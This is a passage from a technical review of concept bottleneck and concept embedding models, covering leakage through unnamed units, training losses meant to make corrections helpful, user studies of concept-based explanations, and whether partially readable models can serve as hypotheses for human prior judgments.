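The same researchers proposed the concept embedding model, which has no separate unnamed units. Of the two vectors it computes from the photo for each concept, c⁺ represents the concept as present and c⁻ represents it as absent. A formula shared by all concepts estimates from both vectors the probability p that the concept is present. The head then receives the mixture

p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻.

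A correction sets p to 1 or 0, so the head receives only one of the vectors. To prepare the head for this, the training program randomly replaces p with the true value a quarter of the time. Models trained without this step, called RandInt, responded less to corrections.

Suppose the vectors for "wolf-like face" have two numbers each, and the husky score weights them by 2 and 1. For one photo, c⁺ is (1, 0.5) and c⁻ is (−1, 0). If p is 0.1, the head receives (−0.8, 0.05), which contributes −1.55 to the score. Correcting p to 1 changes the contribution to 2.5. For another photo, c⁺ is (0.2, −0.4) and p is already 1, so the contribution is 0. Once p is corrected, a reader sees the same 100% probability of a wolf-like face for both photos, but the concept adds 2.5 to the husky score for the first and nothing for the second.

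A person can therefore read the probabilities in a concept embedding model, but not the vectors. Even a linear head gives no fixed weight to a wolf-like face, so its weights don't form a rule about huskies.

The vectors also encode more than the concepts they are named after. In the bird model, the vectors for "has white wings" formed two clear groups, one for birds with white wings and one for the rest. Within each group, birds of the same species lay close together, which wouldn't happen if the vectors recorded only wing colour. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained models on 28 of the 112 bird attributes, then used their bottlenecks to predict the other 84. They reached 94.33% accuracy with the vectors of a concept embedding model and 91.83% with a hybrid model. They take this as evidence that the vectors are more interpretable, but it is also evidence of leakage, because a vector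 named after white wings may be helping to predict the shape of a beak.

Their measure of how well a vector matches its concept can't detect this leakage. It groups photos with similar vectors and checks whether the photos in each group have the same label for the concept, so the score doesn't fall if the groups also separate species.

Similarly, a few deliberately wrong corrections barely reduced the accuracy of a concept embedding model, but reduced a standard model's accuracy much more. The researchers suggest that even the wrong vector carries useful information about the answer. This protects people from their own mistakes, but it also means that the answer depends only partly on whether the concept is present.

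### The argument for benign leakage

In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that researchers should try to control leakage instead of eliminating it. He reasoned that real concept lists are usually incomplete, and that a strict bottleneck, which passes on only the concepts, then loses accuracy. He cited user studies as evidence that people rarely accept such a loss, even for a more interpretable model. If these premises hold, the head needs some way to receive I(Y; X | C), the information about the answer that is in the photo but not in the true concept values. This information is leakage by definition, so the remaining question is whether a model can receive it and still respond properly to corrections.

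Espinosa Zarlenga calls the third premise a weak assumption, but much of the argument depends on it. Someone who mainly wants to know how a model reaches its answers might well choose a less accurate model that uses no unnamed information.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both assume that the model's representation of each concept has two parts: C̄, which a correction changes, and R, which it leaves unchanged. In a hybrid model, C̄ is the named value and R consists of the unnamed units.

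The first condition is sufficiency:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

For someone who knows the true concepts, R must say about as much about the answer as the whole photo does. The second condition is localisation:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where −i stands for all the other concepts and Ĉ for their representations in the model. What a concept says about the answer must be in the part that a correction changes.

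Suppose a kennel charges $1 extra for a long coat and $10 extra for a large dog. Half the dogs have long coats and half are large, independently of each other. A model predicts the extra charge from a photo, and "long coat" is its only named concept. Once coat length is known, the photo adds 1 bit of information about the charge, namely the dog's size. An unnamed unit that records size supplies this bit, so the leakage is sufficient. Coat length also carries 1 bit about the charge, and the named value still supplies it when the unnamed unit is known, so the leakage is localised. If a second unnamed unit recorded coat length, the named value would add nothing. The head could then predict the charge without using the named value, in which case correcting that value would have no effect.

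Localisation is less suitable when traits interact. Suppose a dog is a husky only if it has both a wolf-like face and blue eyes, each with probability one half, and only the face is on the list. If an unnamed unit records the eyes perfectly, the left side of the condition is 0.5 bits and the right side is 0.31, so the condition fails noticeably even though the model has separated the two traits correctly.

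### Training with every concept corrected

Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage by adding a term, L_int, to the task and concept losses. To compute it for each training photo, the program replaces every concept value with the true one, keeps the unnamed units as they are, and measures the task loss of the resulting prediction. If there are no unnamed units, a head trained on L_int alone learns only from human labels, as in independent training. In a hybrid model, the head has to learn to combine true concept values with the unnamed ones. The extra computation is small, and increased training time by about 10% for a concept embedding model.

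He proves that minimising L_int maximises sufficiency under certain conditions. With the best possible head, the loss equals H(Y | C, R), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the true concepts and the unnamed values are known. This can be written as

H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by increasing the second term, which means putting more information about the answer into R. The proof assumes that a correction leaves R unchanged and that the head can make full use of C and R, which a linear head often can't.

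He has no such proof for localisation, but suggests that it follows from the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. It should be simpler for the head to use the true concept values it receives than for the encoder to store the same information again in the unnamed units.

The method also requires the leaked information to be stored where corrections don't overwrite it. In a jointly trained model without unnamed units, the leaked information is in the concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga tested such a model on animal photos with only 9 of the 85 available attributes. With L_int, it began with higher accuracy than an independently trained model, but its accuracy fell as he corrected its concepts.

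### Birds with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units

Espinosa Zarlenga used L_int to train a hybrid bird model with 22 attributes and a side channel of 500 unnamed units. Its accuracy was 73.31%, compared with 47.61% for the strict model. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with an average AUC of 93.65% for the hybrid model and 93.90% for the strict one. Without L_int, corrections had hardly helped the hybrid model. With it, accuracy rose as he corrected more concepts, and after several corrections the hybrid model was more accurate than the strict model with all 22 concepts corrected.

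He then compared the two linear heads. For each species, he took the five largest weights in each model and counted how many the two lists had in common.

| Models compared | Average overlap out of five |
|---|---|
| Two strict models with different random starting points | 4.45 |
| Hybrid model with L_int and a strict model | 4.31 |
| Hybrid model without L_int and a strict model | 2.01 |

The difference between 4.31 and 4.45 is not statistically significant. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the hybrid model uses the concepts much as the strict model does, and asks why people should call one interpretable but not the other.

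The overlap shows that L_int moved the largest weights onto named concepts, mostly the same ones as in the strict model, but it doesn't show how much of the answer these concepts account for. Suppose five named concepts each have a weight of 2 and a value of 1, so they contribute 10 to a species' score. If 500 unnamed units each have a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1, none of these weights is among the five largest, but together the units contribute 50. The unnamed units can also take values far above 1, so even a small weight can have a large effect.

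The unnamed units appear to have a large effect on the hybrid model's answers. The hybrid model correctly identified about 26 more birds per hundred than the strict model, although its values for the named concepts were no better. Unnamed information must therefore have decided the answer for many birds.

### Switching off the side channel

Debot and Marra propose a more direct test. They replace the values in the side channel with constants, such as the averages over the training data, and check whether the model's answer changes. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same.

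They also give a formula for the score's uncertainty. For a test with 1,000 inputs, the formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points, although their worked example gives only 2 points.

Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't report this score for his bird model, but the accuracies limit how high it could be. If turning off the unnamed units made the hybrid model only as accurate as the strict one, it would lose 25.7 percentage points of accuracy. Its answer would have to change for at least 25.7% of the birds, so its score could be no higher than about 74%.

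Espinosa Zarlenga objects that most claims about leakage making models less interpretable are unfalsifiable, because the people who make them don't define interpretability in a measurable way. Debot and Marra had published a measurable definition eight months earlier, under which a prediction isn't fully interpretable if it changes when the side channel is turned off. They point out that a model can be easy to correct while its side channel still carries much of the information about the task, and the bird model seems to be an example.

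They tested several designs on photos of faces and on pairs of handwritten digits, where the task was to add the digits. Models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on their side channels, even in the addition task, where the concepts identify the digits and therefore determine the answer. A neural-network head could have learned to add from the concepts alone, but training did not reward it for doing so.

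To discourage this dependence, Debot and Marra added a penalty for differences between the predictions with and without the side channel. Neural-network heads then learned to add the digits accurately without the side channel. On the faces, the penalty also made a linear head more informative, because the largest weights for predicting "young" now belonged to concepts such as gray hair, whereas many had belonged to unnamed units before. Accuracy on the face tasks was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also made corrections more effective.

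With a linear head, however, the models that added digits could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. This is because a linear head can't represent some combinations of concepts, such as the staircase lamp's rule that exactly one switch is up. But if one unnamed unit records that only the left switch is up and another that only the right switch is up, the head can add the two. These units only combine information already in the concepts, in a way the head can't. Simplifying the head to make it readable can therefore make the model depend more on unreadable values in the side channel.

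This is also a reason not to adopt some researchers' proposal that the side channel contain nothing about the concepts. Debot and Marra argue that such a rule would deprive simple heads of useful combinations. The rule also wouldn't stop the model from relying on unnamed information about other things.

Their score can miss a dependence that doesn't change the answers on the test inputs. Suppose every husky in the test photos has a wolf-like face and stands on snow, and an unnamed unit detects the snow. If the face alone is enough for the right answer, switching off the unit changes nothing and the score is 100%. The same unit could still change the answer for a husky on a lawn.

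### How a true correction can increase the error

Verghese and colleagues later examined whether benign leakage guarantees that corrections help. Espinosa Zarlenga was one of the researchers. They define intervention harm as

average loss after correcting a set of concepts − average loss without corrections,

with the unnamed units unchanged. If the result is positive, true information from a person has made the predictions worse.

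They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. Their proof constructs a model that works like a version of the kennel model that gets the coat wrong in 1% of photos. Its unnamed unit is 1 if the model predicts a long coat for a small dog or a short coat for a large dog, and 0 otherwise. The head works out the dog's size by comparing the unit with the coat value, and then adds up the charges.

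If the model predicts the wrong coat value, the head still computes the right size, because the unit was calculated from the same wrong value. The predicted charge is off by only $1. If a person then corrects the coat value, the unit doesn't change, so the head compares it with a value it wasn't calculated from and computes the wrong size.

| Dog whose coat the model got wrong | True charge | Prediction | Prediction after correcting the coat |
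|---|---|---|---|
| Large, short coat | $10 | $11 | $0 |
| Large, long coat | $11 | $10 | $1 |
| Small, short coat | $0 | $1 | $10 |
| Small, long coat | $1 | $0 | $11 |

The correction replaces an error of $1 with an error of $10. Over all dogs, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. If the kennel charged $100 extra for large dogs, the average would rise to 100 instead. The share of exactly right predictions is 99% before and after the correction.

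The theorem assumes only approximate sufficiency. Someone who knows the true coat can work out the size from the unnamed unit except in the 1% of photos where the model got the coat wrong. The unit therefore supplies 0.92 bits of the 1 bit that exact sufficiency requires. The harm occurs in that 1% of photos, which also account for the missing 0.08 bits. A gap that is tiny in bits can mean a large loss if the task heavily penalizes those particular mistakes.

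The result contradicts at most part of the June argument. Espinosa Zarlenga had already described benign leakage as necessary for a model to be both accurate and correctable, but not sufficient, because the head must also use the information properly. L_int measures the error after correction, so it would give the kennel model a high loss. If the unnamed unit recorded the size directly, that loss could be zero. The theorem therefore shows that the two conditions don't guarantee helpful corrections, but it isn't a counterexample to training with L_int.

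### Correcting only some of the concepts

L_int trains the model for the case in which every concept is correct, but a person looking at a photo will usually correct only a few. The head then receives corrected values, uncorrected values and unnamed units in a combination that may never have occurred in training.

Verghese and colleagues tested this on birds, using 80 lists of 50 attributes and hybrid models with 32 unnamed units. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and measured the average loss on the test photos after each correction. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss without L_int and slightly lowered it with L_int. But even with L_int, 91.2% of the sampled correction paths passed through at least one harmful state, in which the loss was higher than with no corrections. Harm was more common and more severe when the list left more of the differences between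 species unexplained.

To reduce this harm, the researchers added a monotonicity loss. During training, the program picks a random set of corrected concepts, corrects one more, and adds the penalty

max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it).

The penalty is zero if the extra correction helps or makes no difference. The penalty can change the unnamed units and the head, but not the concept values, because the model could then reduce the penalty by making its concept predictions less accurate.

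With both L_int and the monotonicity loss, the share of paths with a harmful state fell from 91.2% to 51.4%, while accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%. In simulated data with five concepts, where the researchers could test every possible order of corrections, the monotonicity loss reduced the worst harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7%.

More than half of the bird paths still included a harmful state, but the researchers counted a state as harmful if it raised the loss by more than 0.00000001. The worst state found for each model raised the loss by an average of only 0.0054 with L_int alone and 0.0004 with both losses. An increase of 0.0054 is about the same as lowering the probability of the correct species from 70% to 69.6%. These figures are averages over all the test photos, so the increase could be larger for some photos, which matters because a person correcting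 a model works on one photo at a time.

The training made the models easier to correct, but it also made their uncorrected concept values less accurate. L_int raised the mean squared error of these values from 0.141 to 0.156, and adding the monotonicity loss lowered it only to 0.146.

### Correctable units without concept training

In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga applied L_int to a network without a bottleneck or a concept loss. He assigned a bird attribute to each of 22 units near the end of the network. During training, the program replaced the units' values with the true attributes whenever it calculated L_int, but it never trained the units to predict those attributes.

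The network still learned to respond to corrections, and it identified more birds when he set the units to the true values after training. Without corrections, the units reflected their attributes only roughly, with an average AUC of 81%, compared with 94% for the strict model's concepts. People could therefore improve this network's answers by supplying attributes, even though its own values for those attributes were much less reliable and most of the information it used did not correspond to any named attribute.

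In this debate, leakage is "harmless" if corrections still improve the answers. This is different from a person being able to read the model and judge in advance how it will reach those answers. Neither L_int nor the monotonicity loss is designed to make that possible, though Debot and Marra's penalty does make the answers depend less on unnamed values.

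## What experiments with people show

Koh and colleagues simulated their expert by copying correct labels from the data, so their results show what correct interventions can achieve but provide little evidence of what people do with such a model. A person reading a husky model might try to understand what "wolf-like face" refers to, predict which breed the model will name, or correct a concept value. They might also judge whether the rule is a plausible account of huskies before seeing how well it works. Imitative generalisation depends on this judgment, but most user studies measure understanding, prediction or correction.

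### Recognising concepts and predicting answers

Some models learn concepts that have no names, so researchers test whether people can make sense of the images that represent each concept. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people picked the odd one out of five images, chose another image that belonged to the same concept, and named concepts in one or two words. Someone who does well on these tasks understands the concept but may not know how it affects the model's answer.

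Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied 125 people recruited online, testing concept recognition and prediction of a model's output in a single task. The model identified scenes, such as bedrooms, and its explanations were weighted lists of concepts. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photo and were shown a score for each of four scenes, calculated from their ticks. They then guessed which scene the model had chosen. The researchers used only photos for which ticking the concepts correctly would give the model's choice the highest score. Another group saw ten example photos for each scene instead of concepts.

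| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per photo | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photos | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept lists, the last column shows how often the participant's ticks gave the highest score to the scene the model had chosen. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The lists were 3 to 5 points better than the example photos, but results varied so much (standard deviations of 22 to 30 points) that the lists may have had no advantage. The screen calculated the scores, so participants' errors with the lists came from misjudging what was in the photo.

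Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing how often explanations of each size matched the model's answer. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend at most 32 concepts, while the bird model of Koh and colleagues has 112. But the limit mostly reflects preference, since recognition had already fallen between 8 and 16 concepts and nobody tested it beyond 32. Reading a rule once is also less work than checking every concept in every photo, so a person judging a rule might cope with a longer list.

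### One model, two explanations

Ramaswamy and colleagues produced these explanations by fitting a formula after the scene model had finished training. The formula predicts the model's answers from concepts that people have labelled in a separate collection of photos. The researchers fitted it once with the ADE20k collection and once with Pascal. The table shows the concepts with the largest weights in each fit for the same model.

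| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

Most people would probably accept the ADE20k explanation of a corn field but object to the dog in the Pascal explanation. The explanations may differ because dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

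The names given to units in the network were just as unstable. The researchers labelled 123 units using both ADE20k and Pascal. The two collections gave very different names to 60 of these units according to the paper's main text, and to 69 according to its appendix. One unit was labelled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both of their concepts, so few of the disagreements occurred because a unit detects two things.

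In a concept bottleneck model, the head's weights are part of the calculation that produces the answer, so they don't depend on a second collection of photos. But if developers name a detector after training by looking at the images that activate it, the name depends on which images they use.

### Correcting concepts in emails and bird photos

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), 705 people classified emails or birds with different amounts of help from a concept bottleneck model. In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The task was fairly familiar, but concepts such as "operational tone" are partly a matter of opinion. In the second, 342 people distinguished Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows, an unfamiliar task whose concepts, such as "striped chest", were easier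 to see.

Each model had six concepts and a linear head, which the researchers trained independently of the encoder. Participants received one of four levels of help: nothing, the model's answer, the answer with the concepts it had detected, or the same information with the option to switch concepts on and off and see whether the answer changed. Everyone classified ten items without feedback, of which the model got eight right and two wrong.

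| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of help were significantly better than none, but no kind was significantly better than another. With birds, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, and they didn't significantly outperform the group that saw only the answer. Someone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 80%, so the best groups beat that strategy by only three points.

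Concepts helped people reject some of the model's mistakes about emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. There was no such benefit with birds. Judging from the overall figures, people who saw fixed concepts were right about roughly half of the birds that the model got wrong, while unaided people were right about roughly 70%. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it suggests that concepts can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

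People were more likely to change concepts that the model had detected wrongly. They changed 22% of the wrongly detected email concepts and 9% of the correctly detected ones. For birds, the figures were 33% and 5%. Bird classifications were right 88% of the time when people had changed at least one concept and 79% otherwise, whereas changing email concepts made no significant difference. Two of the researchers independently labelled the study's items and agreed on 90% of the bird concepts and 74% of the email concepts. The bird task was also less familiar, so the difference in results could be due to clearer concepts, the unfamiliar task, or both.

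An earlier experiment found less benefit. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave concept bottleneck models to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in skin disease and to 104 people playing blackjack. Participants agreed with the models more, but they didn't become significantly more accurate, and their trust was sometimes misplaced. Many used interventions to explore the model. Of the 243 changes blackjack players made, the researchers classified 160 as adjustments and 83 as corrections of errors. Bogani and colleagues point out that each blackjack group had only 13 people and that no group played without a model.

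### Who the averages leave out

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, the group's accuracy on birds rose from 83% to 86%. This was significantly higher than with the answer only, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With everyone included, the difference was far from significant (p = 0.637). On emails, the exclusion didn't change the conclusions.

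Removing inactive people from only one group may leave that group with more motivated participants. The researchers acknowledge this but doubt it explains the whole improvement, because the same exclusion had no comparable effect on the email results. This is reasonable, but motivation could matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or repeatedly left the browser tab. This removed 38 of 401 people from the email study and 209 of 551 from the bird study. Of the 196 people who failed an attention check in the bird study, 130 were in the unaided group and 9 in the group with editable concepts. The unaided people who remained may have been unusually attentive, which would make the model's help look less valuable than it was. To even out the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400. The results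 were the same when only those 400 were counted.

The bird study also shows that people can benefit from a concept without knowing what its detector measures. The researchers reworded some concept names to make them easier to understand. Participants read that "crested head" meant a small tuft of feathers, but its detector was trained on labels for a brown crown. The detector for "warm-coloured eyebrow" was trained on labels for the colour of the nape (the back of the neck). The instructions stated as fact which species each concept predicted, so participants did not need to judge whether the rule was plausible and could treat a highlighted box as a clue even if they saw no crest. Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people understood the concepts.

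### Human errors in concept labels

People who correct a model make mistakes too. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to label two bird photos each. Participants selected the options they thought possible for each of 28 groups of attributes, such as wing colour, and gave each option they selected a probability.

People who estimated the probability that a bird had a given attribute tended to overestimate high probabilities and underestimate low ones, and their most common answers were 0% and 100%. They also rarely chose the unfamiliar colour "buff", even when it was right. Most people's probabilities were reasonably accurate overall, partly because they correctly ruled out rare attributes such as purple feathers. The researchers compared the answers with average labels for each species, so some apparent errors may be accurate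 descriptions of an individual bird.

When the researchers used these labels to correct a concept embedding model, some corrections made wrong answers right, but others made right answers wrong. Models trained on uncertain labels performed better, but still had problems. The original bird labels used a coarser scale of "guessing", "probably" and "definitely", and how much a correction helped sometimes depended greatly on which number the researchers substituted for "probably".

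Rounding would be especially harmful in prior judgments. If someone rounds a plausibility of 0.1% down to zero, its logarithm becomes minus infinity, and no amount of data can make that hypothesis the most plausible.

### Passing human expectations to a network

Words can give a neural network some human expectations, at least on a small scale. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (2022), Kumar, Correa and colleagues first collected patterns that people find natural. Participants saw a 4 × 4 grid of red and white squares with one square covered, and chose the colour that would make the grid follow a very simple rule. Another participant then received the completed grid with a different square covered. Repeating this many times produces the patterns that people expect most.

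For comparison, the researchers trained a small network to fill in covered squares on these grids and used it to generate new ones. The new grids had a similar number of red squares, but reflected the network's predictions as well as the statistics of the human grids.

The test was a game in which a player uncovers all the red squares and as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human grids than on the network's grids. An agent trained by reinforcement learning did better on the network's grids, even though it had trained only on human grids.

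Kumar and colleagues then gave agents a second training task, predicting a numerical summary of a description or program for the hidden grid.

| What the agent also learned to predict | Grids on which it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Network's grids |
| The colours of all the squares | No significant difference |
| Lists of the red squares' positions | Network's grids |
| People's descriptions | Human grids |
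| Programs made of basic drawing steps | No significant difference |
| Programs with reusable parts | Human grids |

People's descriptions made the agent better on human grids but worse on the network's grids, so they didn't improve its play in general. The researchers think abstraction was responsible. A person can write "U shape" instead of listing positions, and the program-writing system developed similar shortcuts by saving pieces of code it used repeatedly. Its programs had a similar effect even though no person wrote them, so human language may be only one way to give an agent such expectations.

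The experiment is still far from imitative generalisation. The grids had only 16 squares, and the researchers expect that collecting enough human descriptions would become very expensive in more complex settings. The programs also needed drawing commands designed for the task. Most importantly, the descriptions influenced the agent's training without making the agent readable, and nobody judged whether its strategy was plausible.

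### Judging a rule before testing it

A few studies come closer to a prior judgment. In *Clarity* (2026), participants judged whether a model's answer was correct by looking only at its concepts, colored green if they supported the answer and red if they counted against it. These participants judged single predictions, and the clinicians who worked with Feng and colleagues rated single concepts, whereas a prior judgment concerns the whole rule.

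Furby and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the data changed after training, for example because different concepts now occurred together. Participants looked at inputs and the model's predictions, then chose concepts to remove. Removing these concepts worked better than removing concepts at random and almost as well as retraining the model. This is encouraging evidence that people can recognise concepts that won't carry over to new data, although the participants had seen the model's predictions before choosing.

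None of these studies asked people to rate a complete rule before seeing how it performed and then checked whether the ratings predicted its accuracy after a distribution shift.

A direct test would use pairs of models that are equally accurate on photos like those in training but have different rules. The photos could be the ones Koh and colleagues made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. One model in a pair could rely on concepts that describe the bird, such as "black wings", and the other on concepts that describe the place, such as "forest path". Participants would see only the concept names and weights, and choose the rule they expected to work better on new photos. The researchers would then shuffle the backgrounds and count how often the chosen rule was more accurate.

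Guessing would be right for half the pairs. If people were right 65% of the time, the study would need about 85 independent pairs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Having more people judge the same few pairs wouldn't make up for having too few pairs, because the question is whether plausibility predicts performance across many rules. Participants could also state how much more plausible they found one rule than the other, since imitative generalisation needs the size of the difference as well as the ranking.

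Participants shouldn't know in advance that the backgrounds will change, or they could reject "forest path" without thinking about birds. Some pairs should also include a strange-sounding rule that works well on the new photos, because otherwise a preference for familiar phrases could look like good judgment. A language model could rate the same pairs to show whether people add anything to a network's prior.

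To test partial readability, some pairs of models should have identical names and weights but different detectors. The "black wings" detector would respond to wings in one model and to the background in the other. Participants who saw only the names and weights could do no better than chance on these pairs. Half the participants could also see how each concept value changes when the bird or the background is hidden, which would show whether that evidence is enough to tell the models apart.

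## Whether partial readability is enough for human prior judgments

A person can read the names and weights of a concept bottleneck model but not its encoder. If such a model is a candidate for the hypothesis z in imitative generalisation, people have to estimate its plausibility from the names and weights alone. The case for thinking this is enough rests on three premises:

1. People can judge the readable part of the model.
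2. The readable part settles how the model will behave on new data.
3. A score for the readable part can therefore stand in for a score for the whole model.

This argument is a reconstruction. No published paper appears to state it in these terms, but anyone who offers a bottleneck model as a readable hypothesis relies on something like it.

### Judging names and weights

People can judge some rules. Someone who reads that a husky has a wolf-like face together with a fluffy coat or pointed ears can check this against what they know about how breeds differ. A head with 22,400 weights is harder to judge, although a reader could take one species at a time. No study has yet tested how well people judge complete rules in advance.

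Concept names can also be ambiguous. "Wolf-like face" might refer to the shape of the muzzle or to the markings around the eyes, so two people who disagree about a rule may be judging different rules. Irving notes that the truth of a sentence about huskies depends on how its terms are defined, and suggests that people should be able to ask what "husky" or "fluffy" means in the hypothesis. A concept bottleneck model cannot answer such questions, so a person can only look at the photos that receive a high value for the concept and guess what they have in common.

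### What the names and weights leave open

The second premise fails even for a small model with sensible names. Take the head from the earlier example:

husky score = 2 × fluffy coat + 1 × pointed ears + 3 × wolf-like face − 3.5.

Suppose two models share this head and the same three names, but the "fluffy coat" detector responds to fur in one model and to snow in the other. In the training photos, every fluffy dog stands on snow and no other dog does, so the two detectors give the same values. On new photos, each detector returns 0.9 when the feature it responds to is present and 0.1 when it is absent. The table shows each model's probability of "husky" for two new photos.

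| New photo | Value for ears | Value for face | Detector responds to fur | Detector responds to snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky on a lawn | 0.8 | 0.8 | 82% | 48% |
| Short-haired dog on snow | 0.8 | 0.5 | 27% | 65% |

The fur model gets both photos right and the snow model gets both wrong, although a reader can't tell the models apart.

From the weights, a reader can see which faulty detectors could change the score most on new data. Each value lies between 0 and 1 and the coat has a weight of 2, so a faulty coat detector can move the score by at most 2. But if all three detectors might be faulty, the score could be anywhere from −3.5 to 2.5, which includes nearly certain answers in both directions.

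### The part of the prior that people can't score

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. The prior for a concept bottleneck model therefore splits into two terms:

log P(z) = log P(names, head) + log P(encoder | names, head).

Neither Christiano nor Barnes divides the prior this way, but the split shows what people leave out when they read only part of a model. They can score the first term, but to score the second they would have to judge how plausible this particular encoder is, given its concept names. Since they can't read the encoder, they have to assume that it computes the named concepts, which gives every encoder with the same names and head the same score.

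The fur model and the snow model therefore get the same human score. If they also fit the training photos equally well, the choice between them depends on the network's own prior.

The snow model may also fit better. Coats are sometimes hard to see, for example when a dog is wet or half hidden behind a sledge. Suppose the fur model gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.5 in 780 of 10,000 training photos, and 0.95 in the rest. The snow is visible in every husky photo, so the snow model gives the correct answer 0.95 every time. Its advantage on each of the 780 photos is ln(0.95/0.5) = 0.64 nats (units of natural logarithm). That adds up to 500 nats, or an average of 0.05 per photo across all 10,000. The snow model therefore gives the full set of correct answers a probability about 10²¹⁷ times higher than the fur model does.

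The names matter even though an advantage this large would also outweigh a low opinion of a rule that openly mentions snow. With readable hypotheses, the search can find a better hypothesis with the same fit. One candidate could describe huskies by their coats and add that the photographers of this collection happened to find them on snow. A person would use the snow as a clue in the training photos and ignore that clue in photos taken on lawns. The table compares this candidate with the others, using invented plausibility scores.

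| Candidate | Human score | Extra fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat rule, detector responds to fur | −2.3 | 0 | −2.3 |
| Rule that names snow | −6.9 | 500 | 493.1 |
| Coat rule with a note about the photographers | −4.6 | 500 | 495.4 |
| Coat rule, detector responds to snow | −2.3 | 500 | 497.7 |

Without the last row, the candidate with the note wins, and it works on lawns. But the model with the hidden snow detector has the highest total, because it combines the human score of a sensible rule with the fit of the snow rule. If people could see what its detector responds to, they would give it the same score as the rule that names snow, and it would lose. So a score for the readable part can't be used as a score for the whole model, at least while the search can vary the unread part.

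### When a person makes the prediction

The 500 nats depend on a trained head using the detector's values. In the original scheme, a person makes the prediction instead, and a code they can't read doesn't improve the likelihood. Snow doesn't help someone who is looking for a fluffy coat, so the hidden model loses its advantage.

The advantage returns when the person accepts a detector's output without checking it. Barnes's blind labeller can't see the coat and has to rely on the detector's value. On the 780 difficult photos, the snow detector leads the labeller to the right answer for the wrong reason, so the labeller's predictions improve as much as the trained head's. Sighted people are in the same position with concepts nobody can perceive, such as a feature of a folding protein. The protection is therefore weakest for concepts people can't perceive, where they most need the detectors,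 and strongest where they could have checked the detectors themselves.

The advantage can also return when a model trained to imitate the person makes nearly all the predictions during the search. Christiano stresses that this model learns only from people's answers and never from the correct labels, so its training doesn't reward it for learning a code. But the search looks for the z that scores highest according to the model, so it can exploit the model's errors. If some wording makes the model assign high probability to the right answer when a person would be unsure, the search will favour that wording. An average error of 0.001 nats per photo adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 photos, which outweighs a 20,000-fold difference in plausibility. Fresh human judgments during the search can correct such errors, provided people base them on the photo and not on a detector's output.

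### The case for partial readability

If a hypothesis had to be readable down to the pixels, human experts couldn't meet that standard either. A vet can recognise a wolf-like face without being able to explain how, and people still discuss breeds with her. Barnes's annotated network is based on the same idea, since some of its parts can remain black boxes.

But we trust a vet's eyesight because we have long experience of how human vision copes with new surroundings, and we know she won't mistake a lawn for short hair. We have no comparable reason to trust a network's detectors. In the bird experiment by Koh and colleagues, each bottleneck model's concept error roughly doubled when the backgrounds changed. A thermometer is a better comparison. Its user needn't know how it works, but someone must have checked it against known temperatures over the range in which people will use it.

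Espinosa Zarlenga argues that experts often give incomplete reasons themselves, and that a model that explains part of its answer in the experts' terms is still useful. He sees no argument for choosing a strict model that explains no more than a leaky one and is much less accurate. He accepts that someone who reads the concepts of a leaky model can't fully reconstruct its reasoning, but he thinks this is true of every model with an incomplete concept list, whether or not it leaks.

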